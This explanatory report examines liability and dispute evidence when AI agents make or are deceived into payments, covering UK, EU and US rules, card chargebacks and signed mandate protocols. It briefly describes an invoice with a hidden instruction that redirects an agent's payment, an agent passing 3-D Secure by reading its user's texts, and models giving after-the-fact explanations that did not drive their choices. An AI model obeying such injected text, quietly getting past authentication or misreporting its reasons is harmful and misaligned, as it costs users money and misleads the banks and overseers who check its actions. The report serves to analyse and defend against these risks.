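The victim's bank must normally reimburse the loss, up to £85,000 per claim. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that the bank that received the money then pays half the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, unless the victim's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

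The rules also set a *standard of caution* for customers, who must take notice of specific warnings from their bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and either report the crime to the police or let the bank do so. A bank can refuse reimbursement only if it proves that the customer failed to meet one of these requirements through gross negligence, which means very serious carelessness. It can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam.

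Ordinary disputes with sellers fall outside the scheme. If a genuine shop sends a faulty camera, or goes bankrupt before sending one, the buyer has a claim against the shop, but not for fraud. If the shop never intended to send a camera, the buyer is a fraud victim. Two buyers who paid and received nothing can therefore get different answers from their banks, depending on what the seller intended.

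### When a fraudster deceives the software

The dishonest shop in the misled agent example is plausible. According to RUSI, fraudsters set up copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, after its own site came down. In June 2026 a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. A person still had to decide whether to buy the shoes. It is unclear whether the reimbursement rules would apply if an agent had made that decision and sent the money by bank transfer.

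The rules apply when a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money. In the misled agent case, the shop deceived a program, and the buyer may not have known about the purchase when it happened. Read literally, the definition does not cover this buyer, but RUSI finds no guidance on how it applies when software is the target.

There are good reasons to read it more generously. The scheme covers very small businesses, and a business can be deceived only through someone who acts for it. If a fake invoice fools a shop's bookkeeper, it would be strange to say nobody deceived the shop. Britain's criminal law has dealt with a similar problem. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, even if no human reads it. A regulator could apply the same idea to reimbursement, but the Act doesn't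 determine what the payment rules mean.

The standard of caution would also be difficult to apply. Suppose the bank displays a warning before the transfer and the agent clicks past it. The customer never saw the warning, so it is hard to call them grossly negligent. The bank can reply that it gave a clear warning to whoever was using the account. It might be reasonable to hold customers responsible if they told their agents to dismiss every warning, but less so if they didn't know their agents could dismiss warnings.

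The buyer could argue instead that the payment was unauthorised. RUSI gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner agreed to let the agent pay suppliers, and has a reasonable argument that this did not include following a stranger's instruction to pay somebody else. The argument would be stronger if the owner had limited the agent to verified bank details. The buyer of the imaginary camera has a weaker case, because they asked the agent to choose a shop, and it did.

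RUSI concludes that such payments may fall outside both sets of protections, one because the payments are too authorised and the other because a human is not involved enough. That risk is greatest for bank transfers. A British buyer who pays by credit card can often claim against the card issuer for the shop's breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the item cost more than £100.

The table shows how the four purchases would probably fare in Europe and Britain.

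| Purchase | Refund as an unauthorised payment | Refund under Article 76 | British fraud reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable flight | Unlikely | No, because the price was expected | No |
| Wrong quantity | Arguable | Possible for a card payment, if the earlier instruction counts as the authorisation | No |
| Misled agent | Arguable if hidden text redirected the payment, weak if the agent believed a false description | No, if the price was normal | Unclear for a bank transfer, no for a card |
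| Change of mind | No | No | No |

### What the new EU regulation would change

The proposed Payment Services Regulation would keep the payer's agreement as the test of whether a payment is authorised. The European Commission's original 2023 draft used "permission" instead of "consent" to avoid confusion with data protection law, but a payment without permission was still unauthorised.

The larger change in the deal that the Parliament and the Council reached in November 2025 is that if a fraudster impersonates a customer's payment provider and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the provider must refund the full amount. The customer has to report the fraud to the police and tell the provider. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could also have to compensate providers for refunds.

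This is narrower than the British scheme because it doesn't cover frauds such as a fake camera shop, which don't involve impersonating a bank. It might not have covered Philipp either, since the fraudster claimed to be working with the authorities. An agent that reads its user's email could well receive a message that appears to come from the bank, and move the user's savings to a "safe" account. It would then be unclear, as in Britain, whether the fraudster had deceived the customer.

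The deal also treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or alters it. The business with the doctored invoice might argue that the fraudster altered its payment, but the fraudster changed the bank details on the invoice before the agent placed the order, and the bank received the order exactly as the agent sent it.

The regulation still awaits the Parliament's final vote, so none of these changes applies yet.

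### Britain considers new rules for agents

The British government began its own review in July. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks, in Question 15, whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), a law firm's summary.

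The Treasury asked about liability without proposing an answer, but it had firmer plans in two related areas. It had already committed to repealing the current rules on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, could write rules based more on outcomes. It also intended to create a right of access for variable recurring payments, which are series of bank payments whose amounts can change. It was still considering the scope of this right, but one option would let a licensed payment service lodge a mandate for the whole series with a customer's bank. If the mandate contained the customer's limits, the bank could check each payment against them before making it.

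The FCA said in October that it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). On 24 November it published guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities accepting them would create.

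The guidance tells firms to consider these liabilities but doesn't specify who should bear them. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that separate FCA advice to consumers describes several ways to delegate, including approving each payment and letting the agent act within set limits. It also tells consumers to find out what protection they would have if a payment went wrong, but they can't yet get a clear answer for cases where the agent is deceived.

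Financial firms must also follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Participants at the June roundtable thought this duty protected customers better than disclosure, because few people read or understand disclosures. The duty could lead a bank to block an obviously strange payment, but it doesn't determine whether the customer legally authorised that payment.

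### Splitting authorisation in two

*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, predicts that British regulators may divide authorisation into two stages. The first would establish whether the user authorised the agent to act, and within which parameters. The second would test whether a particular payment fell within those parameters. If a user gives an agent £100 a month to spend, setting that budget is the first stage, and each purchase must then fit within it. The firm suggests that the company deploying the AI might take some responsibility at the second stage.

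The split would match the evidence each party holds. A bank can often prove that its customer connected an agent, and the agent's company can show what the customer told it to do. PSD2 already has a similar arrangement for payment initiation services. The customer's bank refunds an unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from the service if the service is liable. To avoid liability, the service must prove that its part of the payment worked properly.

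Some participants at the roundtable thought regulators could adapt this licensing category for agents. It would need considerable changes, because a payment initiation service may not alter the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment. That rule assumes the customer has already chosen these details, but a shopping agent is useful largely because it can choose them for the customer.

The second stage also depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. If the only parameter is a budget, all four test purchases pass, and the new test adds nothing to the scope check that the bank or the agent already performs. The apples would fail if the number five counted as a parameter, but the flight would fail only if somebody had specified a minimum connection time.

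*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, proposes asking whether the agent acted within the *substance* of its authority. In one example, an agent misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Both payments go to an approved supplier and may be under the limit, but the customer would not want to pay the same bill twice. The firm thinks customers would not trust agents if they had to bear the loss from every technically permitted payment, but that making providers bear the loss from every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic.

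Article 76 suggests one way to write such a test. The second stage could test whether the payer could reasonably have expected this payment, given the instruction and their past purchases. It could cover the goods as well as the amount. The duplicate payment and the 500 apples would fail. The flight probably would too, because travellers expect to be able to use their tickets. A dull hotel would pass, because a payer who lets an agent choose a hotel should expect some disappointing choices.

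Banks would lose some certainty under this test, because they can check a payment against a number in advance but not against a reasonable expectation. That is a good reason to make the agent's company answer for the second stage, since it has the instruction. Several people at the roundtable preferred clear mandates, which they thought would settle many questions of liability. They also worried that instructions would become more conversational, so customers would no longer know what they were consenting to. They feared that companies would respond with standard instructions that make the agents less useful.

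## How payment disputes are decided and what evidence counts

When a buyer complains about a card payment, the bank that issued the card (the *issuer*) first has to decide what kind of complaint it is. That choice determines which evidence matters and often determines the result. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set most of the procedure. The parties are the buyer, the merchant, the issuer, the *acquirer* (the merchant's bank or payment processor) and the network. The company that runs the buyer's AI agent is not normally a party, although it probably has a record of the buyer's instruction.

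### From complaint to arbitration

If the buyer of the 500 apples paid by card, a dispute would go roughly as follows:

1. The buyer tells the issuer what went wrong.
2. The issuer matches the complaint to one of the network's categories. Visa calls these dispute conditions, and Mastercard calls them reason codes.
3. The grocer may get a chance to end the matter early by sending the issuer details of the order, for example through a Visa service called Order Insight.
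4. If that fails, the issuer files the dispute and takes the money back from the acquirer, which normally takes it from the grocer.
5. The grocer accepts the loss or sends evidence through the acquirer.
6. The issuer reviews the evidence and either drops the claim or continues.
7. If neither side gives way, one of them can ask the network to arbitrate.

An issuer has 120 days from the transaction to open a Mastercard fraud case, according to *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the payment processor Elavon. In a Visa case, an issuer that rejects the merchant's evidence can go to arbitration only under certain conditions, according to Valitor, another processor.

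The network's ruling decides whether the issuer or the merchant's side bears the loss. It doesn't settle the buyer's legal rights, so an issuer can lose the dispute and still owe the buyer a refund under Regulation E or European law.

### Classifying the complaint

| What the buyer says | Usual category | What the merchant needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not authorise this" | Fraud | The cardholder took part in the purchase |
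| "It never arrived" | Goods or services not provided | It delivered them |
| "This is not what I ordered" | Goods or services not as described | They matched the description and the order |
| "I did not mean this" | None | |

A buyer who says "I did not authorise this" denies placing the order, while one who says "this is not what I ordered" admits placing it, so making both claims about one payment weakens each. A record of the buyer's login helps answer the first claim, but it can't show that the parcel contained the right goods.

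Visa usually classes online fraud under condition 10.4, which its *Evolution of Compelling Evidence External FAQs* describes as covering cardholders who say they did not authorise or take part in the payment. Visa also has a condition called "declined authorisation", where "authorisation" means the issuer's approval of the payment rather than the cardholder's. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) separates goods that the merchant did not provide from goods that were defective or not as described.

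None of these categories covers the apple buyer who is honest about what happened. The grocer delivered 500 sound apples, as the agent ordered, and no thief was involved. The airline will also provide the flight it sold. A buyer who has changed their mind and says so truthfully has no category either.

The buyer cheated by the dishonest shop has a good claim because the camera never arrived, regardless of what the agent understood or was authorised to do. The buyer would do better to tell the bank that the camera didn't arrive than to say "my agent was tricked". The second complaint may put the dispute in the fraud category, where the bank can reply that the buyer gave the agent the card.

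Neither Visa nor Mastercard, the two largest card networks, has added a dispute category for agents' mistakes. *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, finds no agent-specific code at Visa or in Mastercard's public guide of May 2026. American Express covers such errors for its own cardholders, according to Kiplinger, but a Visa or Mastercard user has to fit the complaint into an existing category.

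Visa released rules for agents' purchases on 18 April (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, the rules let the agent use only criteria that the cardholder defined, and they require payment instructions to have an expiry date. The agent's platform must keep order confirmations, including the goods, the price and the merchant's contact details, for at least 120 days. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes another rule that makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", which makes it harder to claim fraud when an agent misreads an instruction.

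A platform that keeps a confirmation for only 120 days could also delete it too early. If the traveller books in January for a flight in July, the platform may have lawfully deleted the record of what the agent bought by the time the traveller reaches customs.

A new dispute category for agents' mistakes would let honest buyers describe what happened and show banks how often agents go wrong. But under the present procedure the loss would usually fall on the merchant, and the grocer did nothing wrong by delivering what the agent ordered. People who simply regret a purchase could also easily misuse the category. To make it fair, the agent's company would probably have to provide a record of the buyer's instruction and pay when its software got that instruction wrong.

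### When 3-D Secure moves the loss

A merchant normally bears the loss from online card fraud, but it can often avoid this by authenticating the cardholder through 3-D Secure before taking payment. The merchant's checkout sends the card issuer data about the purchase, the device and the browser, with up to 150 data elements according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article from a US law firm. If the risk looks low, the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity without asking them for anything. Otherwise it issues a *challenge*, such as a request for a code or a fingerprint.

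If the issuer authenticates the cardholder and the payment later turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the merchant. Visa's *Other Fraud*, an older guidance page for merchants, lists authentication as an answer to a fraud dispute. This arrangement is sensible because the issuer carried out the check and only the issuer can improve it.

Some checks produce stronger evidence than others. A fingerprint check tells the issuer that somebody used the cardholder's finger and phone to approve the payment. If the check involved no challenge, the issuer knows only that its software found nothing unusual, and the cardholder may not have noticed the check. Liability for fraud can move to the issuer in both cases.

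The liability shift doesn't protect a merchant against complaints about goods. If the dishonest shop used 3-D Secure properly and then never sent the camera, the buyer could still claim that the goods never arrived. The airline could use a 3-D Secure authentication result to show that the traveller took part in the booking, but not that the traveller wanted a one-hour connection.

Agents often fail these checks for reasons unrelated to the purchase. As FBT Gibbons explains, an agent may connect from a data centre, with no typing rhythm and no touches on a screen. The issuer's system treats this as suspicious and responds with a challenge that the agent can't complete. One workaround lets a merchant or payment platform start the authentication itself and link it to an earlier authentication by the cardholder. Another relies on an exemption for corporate cards, which doesn't suit household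 purchases such as groceries.

An agent that can read its user's text messages may pass the challenge. The issuer would then bear the loss if the payment were fraudulent, and would have no sign that a program had answered.

### Compelling Evidence 3.0

Some cardholders take part in a purchase and later tell the bank it was fraud. Visa designed a rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0 to help merchants answer such claims. It applies to disputes filed since 15 April 2023, according to Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence Acquirer FAQ*, and only to those under condition 10.4.

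The merchant must find two earlier purchases on the same card that the cardholder did not dispute. These must be 120 to 365 days old, according to *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0*, a guide from the processor Checkout.com. The minimum age is useful because the cardholder can usually no longer dispute a purchase by then, so the lack of a complaint is stronger evidence that they accepted it.

The merchant then compares the purchases. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence Merchant FAQs* (2023) lists four items: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection. At least two must match, and one of the two must be the device or the IP address. Writing 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the test is:

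login + address + device + IP ≥ 2, and device + IP ≥ 1

If the evidence meets the criteria, the issuer bears the loss. Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) calls the earlier purchases a "historical footprint".

Suppose the buyer calls the apple order fraud on 10 October. The grocer finds undisputed orders from 3 February and 12 May, which are 249 and 151 days old. The buyer placed both from a laptop at home. Whether the rule helps the grocer now depends on where the agent runs:

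| | Agent on the buyer's laptop | Agent in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Match | Match |
| Delivery address | Match | Match |
| Device | Match | No match |
| IP address | Match | No match |
| Does the grocer's evidence qualify? | Yes | No |

The buyer gave the same instruction in both cases and might have been asleep both times. A relative using the household laptop would also match on every item. A match under the rule is good evidence that an order came from the buyer's usual surroundings, but weaker evidence of who placed it.

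The grocer must also send a description of the items, which could help the buyer. If the February and May orders were for five apples each, they suggest that the buyer did not want 500. But the matching test does not consider quantity, so the grocer can win with records that support the buyer's account of what the agent was supposed to do.

The rule works best for regular customers, because the shop can offer their earlier purchases as evidence. An agent that searches the whole market will often choose a shop its user has never bought from. That shop has no earlier purchases to offer, so a false fraud claim by the user is harder to defeat.

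Merchants don't always have to assemble this evidence after a complaint. In October 2025 Visa began automatically qualifying US payments that go through Visa Secure, its version of 3-D Secure. It was due to introduce a fee for each success in April 2026. Merchants' data can be wrong. Visa's *Introduction of Monitoring Rule for Dispute Condition 10.4* announced a programme to monitor what merchants submit and notify those that break the rules.

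### What an American bank must investigate

The law adds duties that card networks can't remove. PYMNTS reported from a banking conference in November that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and the deadlines also differ.

| | Debit cards and transfers (Regulation E) | Credit cards (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the consumer's notice | 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the error | 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the error, in writing |
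| First step | The bank investigates promptly | The issuer acknowledges the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute |
| Deadline for a decision | 10 business days, or up to 45 days if the bank credits the account provisionally; up to 90 days for most debit card purchases | Two complete billing cycles, and no more than 90 days |
| The money in the meantime | The bank provides a provisional credit if it takes the longer period | The consumer can withhold the disputed amount |
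| Complaints about goods | Not an error in themselves | Covered if the consumer did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed |

Under Regulation E, the bank must report its findings within three business days of finishing its investigation and correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and, if asked, provide the documents it relied on. The CFPB adds that the bank can't wait for the consumer to send more information before it starts investigating, or insist that the consumer contact the merchant first, even if a network's rules allow that.

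The bank's investigation must also be reasonable. In a 2019 case the CFPB faulted a bank that summarily rejected claims from consumers who had bought from the same merchant before. The bank had ignored other relevant information, including the consumers' statements that the payments were unauthorised or for the wrong amount.

Under Compelling Evidence 3.0, two earlier purchases can be enough for a merchant to win a dispute against the issuer, but they don't entitle the issuer to reject a consumer's Regulation E claim without investigating further. If a relative took the card and ordered from the usual grocer on the family laptop, the issuer might lose the dispute with the grocer and still have to refund the cardholder.

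#### Goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed

Regulation Z lets credit card users complain about goods without claiming fraud. Its official commentary lists delivery of the wrong quantity as one way a merchant can fail to deliver goods as agreed. The grocer's agreement was for 500 apples, though, so the buyer who wanted five would have to show that no such agreement existed. That depends on the agent's authority and the law of mistake.

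The buyer could refuse the delivery and argue that they never accepted the apples. State law usually determines whether a buyer has accepted goods. The commentary's example is a consumer who refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, and these apples do comply, so the argument is weak, though not hopeless. A buyer who complains only about the quality of goods they accepted can't use this provision.

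The misled buyer has the clearest case. The shop agreed to send a camera and sent nothing, so the payment was for goods not delivered as agreed. The issuer can reject the claim only after a reasonable investigation finds that the shop delivered or sent the camera. Someone who paid by debit card has no such right under Regulation E and relies instead on the card network's dispute category for goods not provided.

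Buyers who merely regret a purchase may also use this provision, at the merchant's expense. Goodwin adds that a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its payment processor. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent's platform, but small ones often can't.

### How the British ombudsman separates authentication from consent

A British customer who disagrees with a bank's decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. When the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the ombudsman decides what probably happened. If the customer accepts the final decision, it binds the bank.

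An ombudsman can accept that the bank's records are accurate and still find that the customer did not consent. Suppose a man disputes six payments totalling £900 to a betting site. The bank shows that each came from his phone with the correct passcode.

In one version, the betting account is in his name and he used the phone to pay his rent between two of the bets. He cannot explain how somebody else could have taken the phone and put it back. An ombudsman would probably conclude that he made the payments.

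In another case, the man's teenage son knew the passcode, had the betting account in his own name and received the winnings. The man complained as soon as he saw his statement. The bank's records are identical, but the man probably did not consent. The bank could still argue that he was grossly negligent with the passcode.

The result could change again if the man had regularly let his son pay for things with the phone, because an ombudsman may treat payments made by someone with unrestricted access as authorised. Months of unsupervised spending would be stronger evidence that the man consented to the bets than permission to buy one pizza.

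When an agent logs in as its user, the bank's records would be much the same whether the user or the agent made the payment, so an ombudsman would need to see the user's instruction and the agent's settings. An AI company that is not a regulated financial firm is generally outside the ombudsman's jurisdiction. The customer may therefore have to supply the instruction and settings, and could leave out parts that weaken their case.

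### Evidence for each standard

Banks, courts and developers could avoid some confusion by deciding which standard to apply before they look at the evidence. Each row of the table covers a kind of evidence that someone could plausibly collect for an agent's purchase.

| Standard | Evidence | Who usually has it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Login, device and connection records; the 3-D Secure result | Bank and merchant | An agent or relative can look like the buyer |
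| Consent | The terms and limits on the screen, and the buyer's approval | Agent's company or bank | The buyer may have approved without reading |
| Consent | Any withdrawal, and who received it | Agent's company or bank | A message to the agent may never have reached the bank |
| Intent | The original request | Agent's company | It leaves out whatever the buyer took for granted |
| Intent | Context, such as a calendar or earlier messages | Buyer and agent's company | Either can select the helpful parts |
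| Intent | Past purchases | Merchant and bank | Needs change, and an agent may have made the earlier purchases too |
| Intent | How soon the buyer objected | Bank and merchant | People can regret a purchase quickly and discover an error slowly |
| Intent | Whether the buyer kept or used the goods | Buyer and merchant | Returning them may be impossible or too expensive |

Evidence of intent is the hardest to collect through the present system. According to TinyFish, neither major network's public dispute guide has a field for the buyer's mandate or a standard for evidence of how the agent reached its decision. A payments specialist interviewed in PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* argues for keeping the buyer's instruction so that somebody can check consent later. Goodwin considers a voice prompt or a ticked box inadequate and recommends a record of what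 the consumer reviewed and agreed to, when, and under what conditions.

On 25 November the shopping platform Shopify announced that it would give its merchants more evidence for disputes over agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). A buyer with a genuine complaint would need comparable access to the agent's records.

#### Judging a purchase after it has gone wrong

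A one-hour connection looks much worse to someone who knows the traveller missed the second flight. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not. They did so even when they tried to answer as if they didn't know.

A reviewer could reduce this bias by looking only at the information the agent had when it paid, such as the request, the itinerary and the other flights on sale. Somebody else could wait to reveal that the traveller missed the connection until the reviewer had judged the booking. The same method would also catch bad bookings that turned out well. If the customs queue had been short, the traveller would have had no reason to complain, even though the agent had taken the same risk.

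The agent's later explanation needs similar caution. If a user asks a language model why it chose the flight, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. A log made during the booking is better evidence, especially if it lists the flights the agent rejected.

#### What a quick complaint is worth

Buyers who receive something they didn't want often complain soon, but so do some who regret a purchase. The useful comparison is how much more often the first group complains quickly. To take invented numbers, suppose 80% of buyers complain within a day when an agent makes an error, and 40% of those who dispute a purchase out of regret do so as quickly. In odds form:

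odds of error after a quick complaint = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 0.4)

If error and regret are equally likely before the timing of the complaint is considered, a quick complaint makes error twice as likely as regret. A bank that relied on speed alone would therefore give one in three of its refunds to buyers who simply regretted the purchase.

A slow complaint can also be misleading. The buyer of the apples will notice a problem within minutes of delivery, while the traveller may not learn about the customs queue until the day of the flight. The relevant delay starts when the buyer could reasonably have noticed the problem.

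Keeping the goods is also stronger evidence of approval in some cases than in others. A buyer who wears a coat for a month has probably accepted it, but a buyer with 495 surplus apples may have kept them because the grocer wouldn't take them back. Before treating kept goods as approved, a bank should check whether the buyer offered to return them.

#### False claims and honest mistakes

*Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard, puts the value of chargebacks in 2025 at $34 billion. These are card payments that cardholders disputed and banks charged back to merchants. In Elavon's figures for 2024, 41% of Mastercard chargebacks carried the code for missing cardholder authorisation. Both figures include honest claims, so neither measures how often buyers lie.

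Such a measure would be hard to produce because a false claim that succeeds looks like a genuine one in the bank's records, and a genuine claim can fail because the buyer has no proof. It would also be wrong to count every claim that a merchant defeats as attempted fraud, since Visa notes that some cardholders report fraud because the merchant's name on the statement is unclear or confusing.

Agents could make these honest mistakes more common. When an agent chooses the shop, the buyer may first see the shop's name on the card statement and assume that somebody has stolen the card. Showing the buyer their original request to the agent next to the order could clear up the mistake before the bank files a dispute. It would also make a false claim of theft harder to maintain, although a buyer who admits that the agent placed the order could still say that the agent bought the wrong thing.

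## Signed records of what the user asked for

The company that runs an agent usually holds the buyer's request, but a log on its server is weak evidence because the company could have edited it to avoid paying for its software's mistake. Google and Mastercard have published designs in which the user approves a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy.

### What a signature adds to a log

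A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The user's phone keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. Suppose the user wants to sign a *mandate*, a recorded statement of what an agent may buy or pay and under what limits. The phone reduces the mandate to a short code called a hash and then applies the private key:

h = H(mandate)

signature = Sign(private key, h)

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the mandate. If someone changes $600 to $6,000, the hash changes and the check fails. The codes that European banks use for payments also detect such changes, but in a typical design the bank has the same secret key as the phone, so it could have calculated the code itself. A company without the user's private key can't produce the user's signature, so it can't invent a mandate after a complaint. Hiding an inconvenient mandate is also harder if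 the shop has a copy.

The signature shows that somebody used the key on the phone, but not that this person read the mandate or that the mandate matches what they meant.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three records in that version. An intent mandate recorded the user's request, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a third mandate covered the payment.

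The current version of AP2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers how the agent pays and goes to the user's wallet provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either can be *open*, meaning it contains only limits, or *closed*, meaning it applies to one particular purchase.

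Users approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the designers treat every agent as a possible attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden text from misleading an agent. The table shows how an agent would buy the $540 flight when the traveller is present and when they are asleep.

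| Stage | Traveller present | Traveller asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The traveller asks for a trip | The traveller asks for a trip and approves limits, which the trusted surface signs as open mandates |
| Search | The agent picks a flight, and the airline signs the details and price | The same |
| Approval | The traveller sees this flight and approves it, and the trusted surface signs closed mandates | The agent signs closed mandates with its own key |
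| Wallet's check | The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token | It also checks the payment against the traveller's limits |
| Merchant's check | The airline checks that the traveller approved the checkout it signed | It also checks the checkout against the traveller's limits |
| Afterwards | The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts | The same |

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the airline's checkout, so a thief can't use the approval to pay for a different basket. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. The open mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

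AP2 also deals with two assistants each spending the full budget. After presenting a closed mandate, an agent must not use the same open mandate for another purchase unless it receives a signed rejection. This rule would prevent the second $540 ticket, but its enforcement depends mainly on the agent's own software. Wallet providers and networks may reject overlapping mandates, though the protocol doesn't require them to. The current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

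The strength of the evidence depends on whose key signs the mandate. The user can sign it with their own digital credential, or the company that provides the agent can sign it with the company's key after getting the user's approval on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to trust the company's claim that the user approved. If the user later accuses the company of inventing the approval, the company's signature does little to prove that the user gave it.

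### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent in early 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, describes up to three layers of signatures:

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the user's card credential | The user's identity, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
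| 2, user present | The user's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | Limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent | The agent | The final purchase, split between the network and the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the public key needed to check the next, so a card network can start with a credential provider it trusts, confirm that the user's device signed the limits, and then confirm that the approved agent signed the purchase. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body for login standards that now also develops AP2, says the user must also complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint scan.

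Software can check the amount, the payee, the merchant and whether an item is on the approved list. The specification treats product names, brands, colours and sizes as descriptive information. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, note that the standard binds the amount, merchant and time window, but carries the user's open-ended instructions with no claim that it enforces them. They think the standard's name could mislead people into believing that somebody has verified the intent itself.

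Suppose a user asks for a quiet keyboard under $80 from either of two shops, and the agent buys a loud one for $75 from one of them. The purchase passes the checks on price and shop. The word "quiet" doesn't block the purchase, but it may be in the record for a person to read after the user complains.

#### Who sees which part

Both systems use a format that lets an agent reveal parts of a signed record and hide the rest. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JWTs (SD-JWT)*, define it. Before signing, the software replaces each detail that might need hiding with a hash:

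hash = H(random number, field name, value)

To reveal the detail, the agent sends the random number, the field name and the value. The recipient hashes all three and compares the result with the signed hash. If the hash did not include the random number, a recipient could discover a hidden price by hashing every price from $1 to $1,000 until one matched.

The merchant receives the checkout details, and the card network receives the payment details. An airline therefore doesn't need to learn that the traveller would have paid $600 for a $540 seat, or which other airlines the traveller had approved. The network doesn't need to know what someone bought at a pharmacy.

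This protects privacy but creates a problem in disputes, because customers usually complain to their card issuer first, and the issuer may hold only the payment half. A shared hash links each checkout to its payment, but AP2 doesn't yet specify an automatic way to request the other half, and both specifications leave dispute procedures to others. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards and 3-D Secure, is working on part of this problem. Its planned framework would let the parties to a card payment see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, which they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

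### A mandate for the unusable flight

On Monday evening a traveller types, "Get me to Denver on 12 March for under $600". The agent drafts the open mandates, the traveller approves them, and the agent starts searching. In simplified form, the mandates contain these limits:

```
Signed:      Monday 21:00, with the traveller's key
Agent:       the travel agent program's public key
Expires:     Friday 18:00
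Merchants:   Airline A, Airline B or Airline C
Item:        one ticket to Denver, 12 March
Amount:      up to $600
Card:        the traveller's card ending 7305
```

On Tuesday night the agent buys the ticket with the one-hour connection. Software compares the purchase with each limit:

| Field | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Signed with the named program's key | Pass |
| Expiry | Bought on Tuesday at 23:40 | Pass |
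| Merchants | Chose Airline B | Pass |
| Item | Bought one ticket to Denver for 12 March | Pass |
| Amount | Paid $540 | Pass |
| Card | Used the card ending 7305 | Pass |

Unlike a bank, the airline has the full itinerary when it checks the checkout mandate. The flight passes only because the mandate contains no limit on connections. One more line would have stopped it:

```
Connections: at least 120 minutes each
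```

The airline's software would compare 60 minutes with 120 and reject the purchase.

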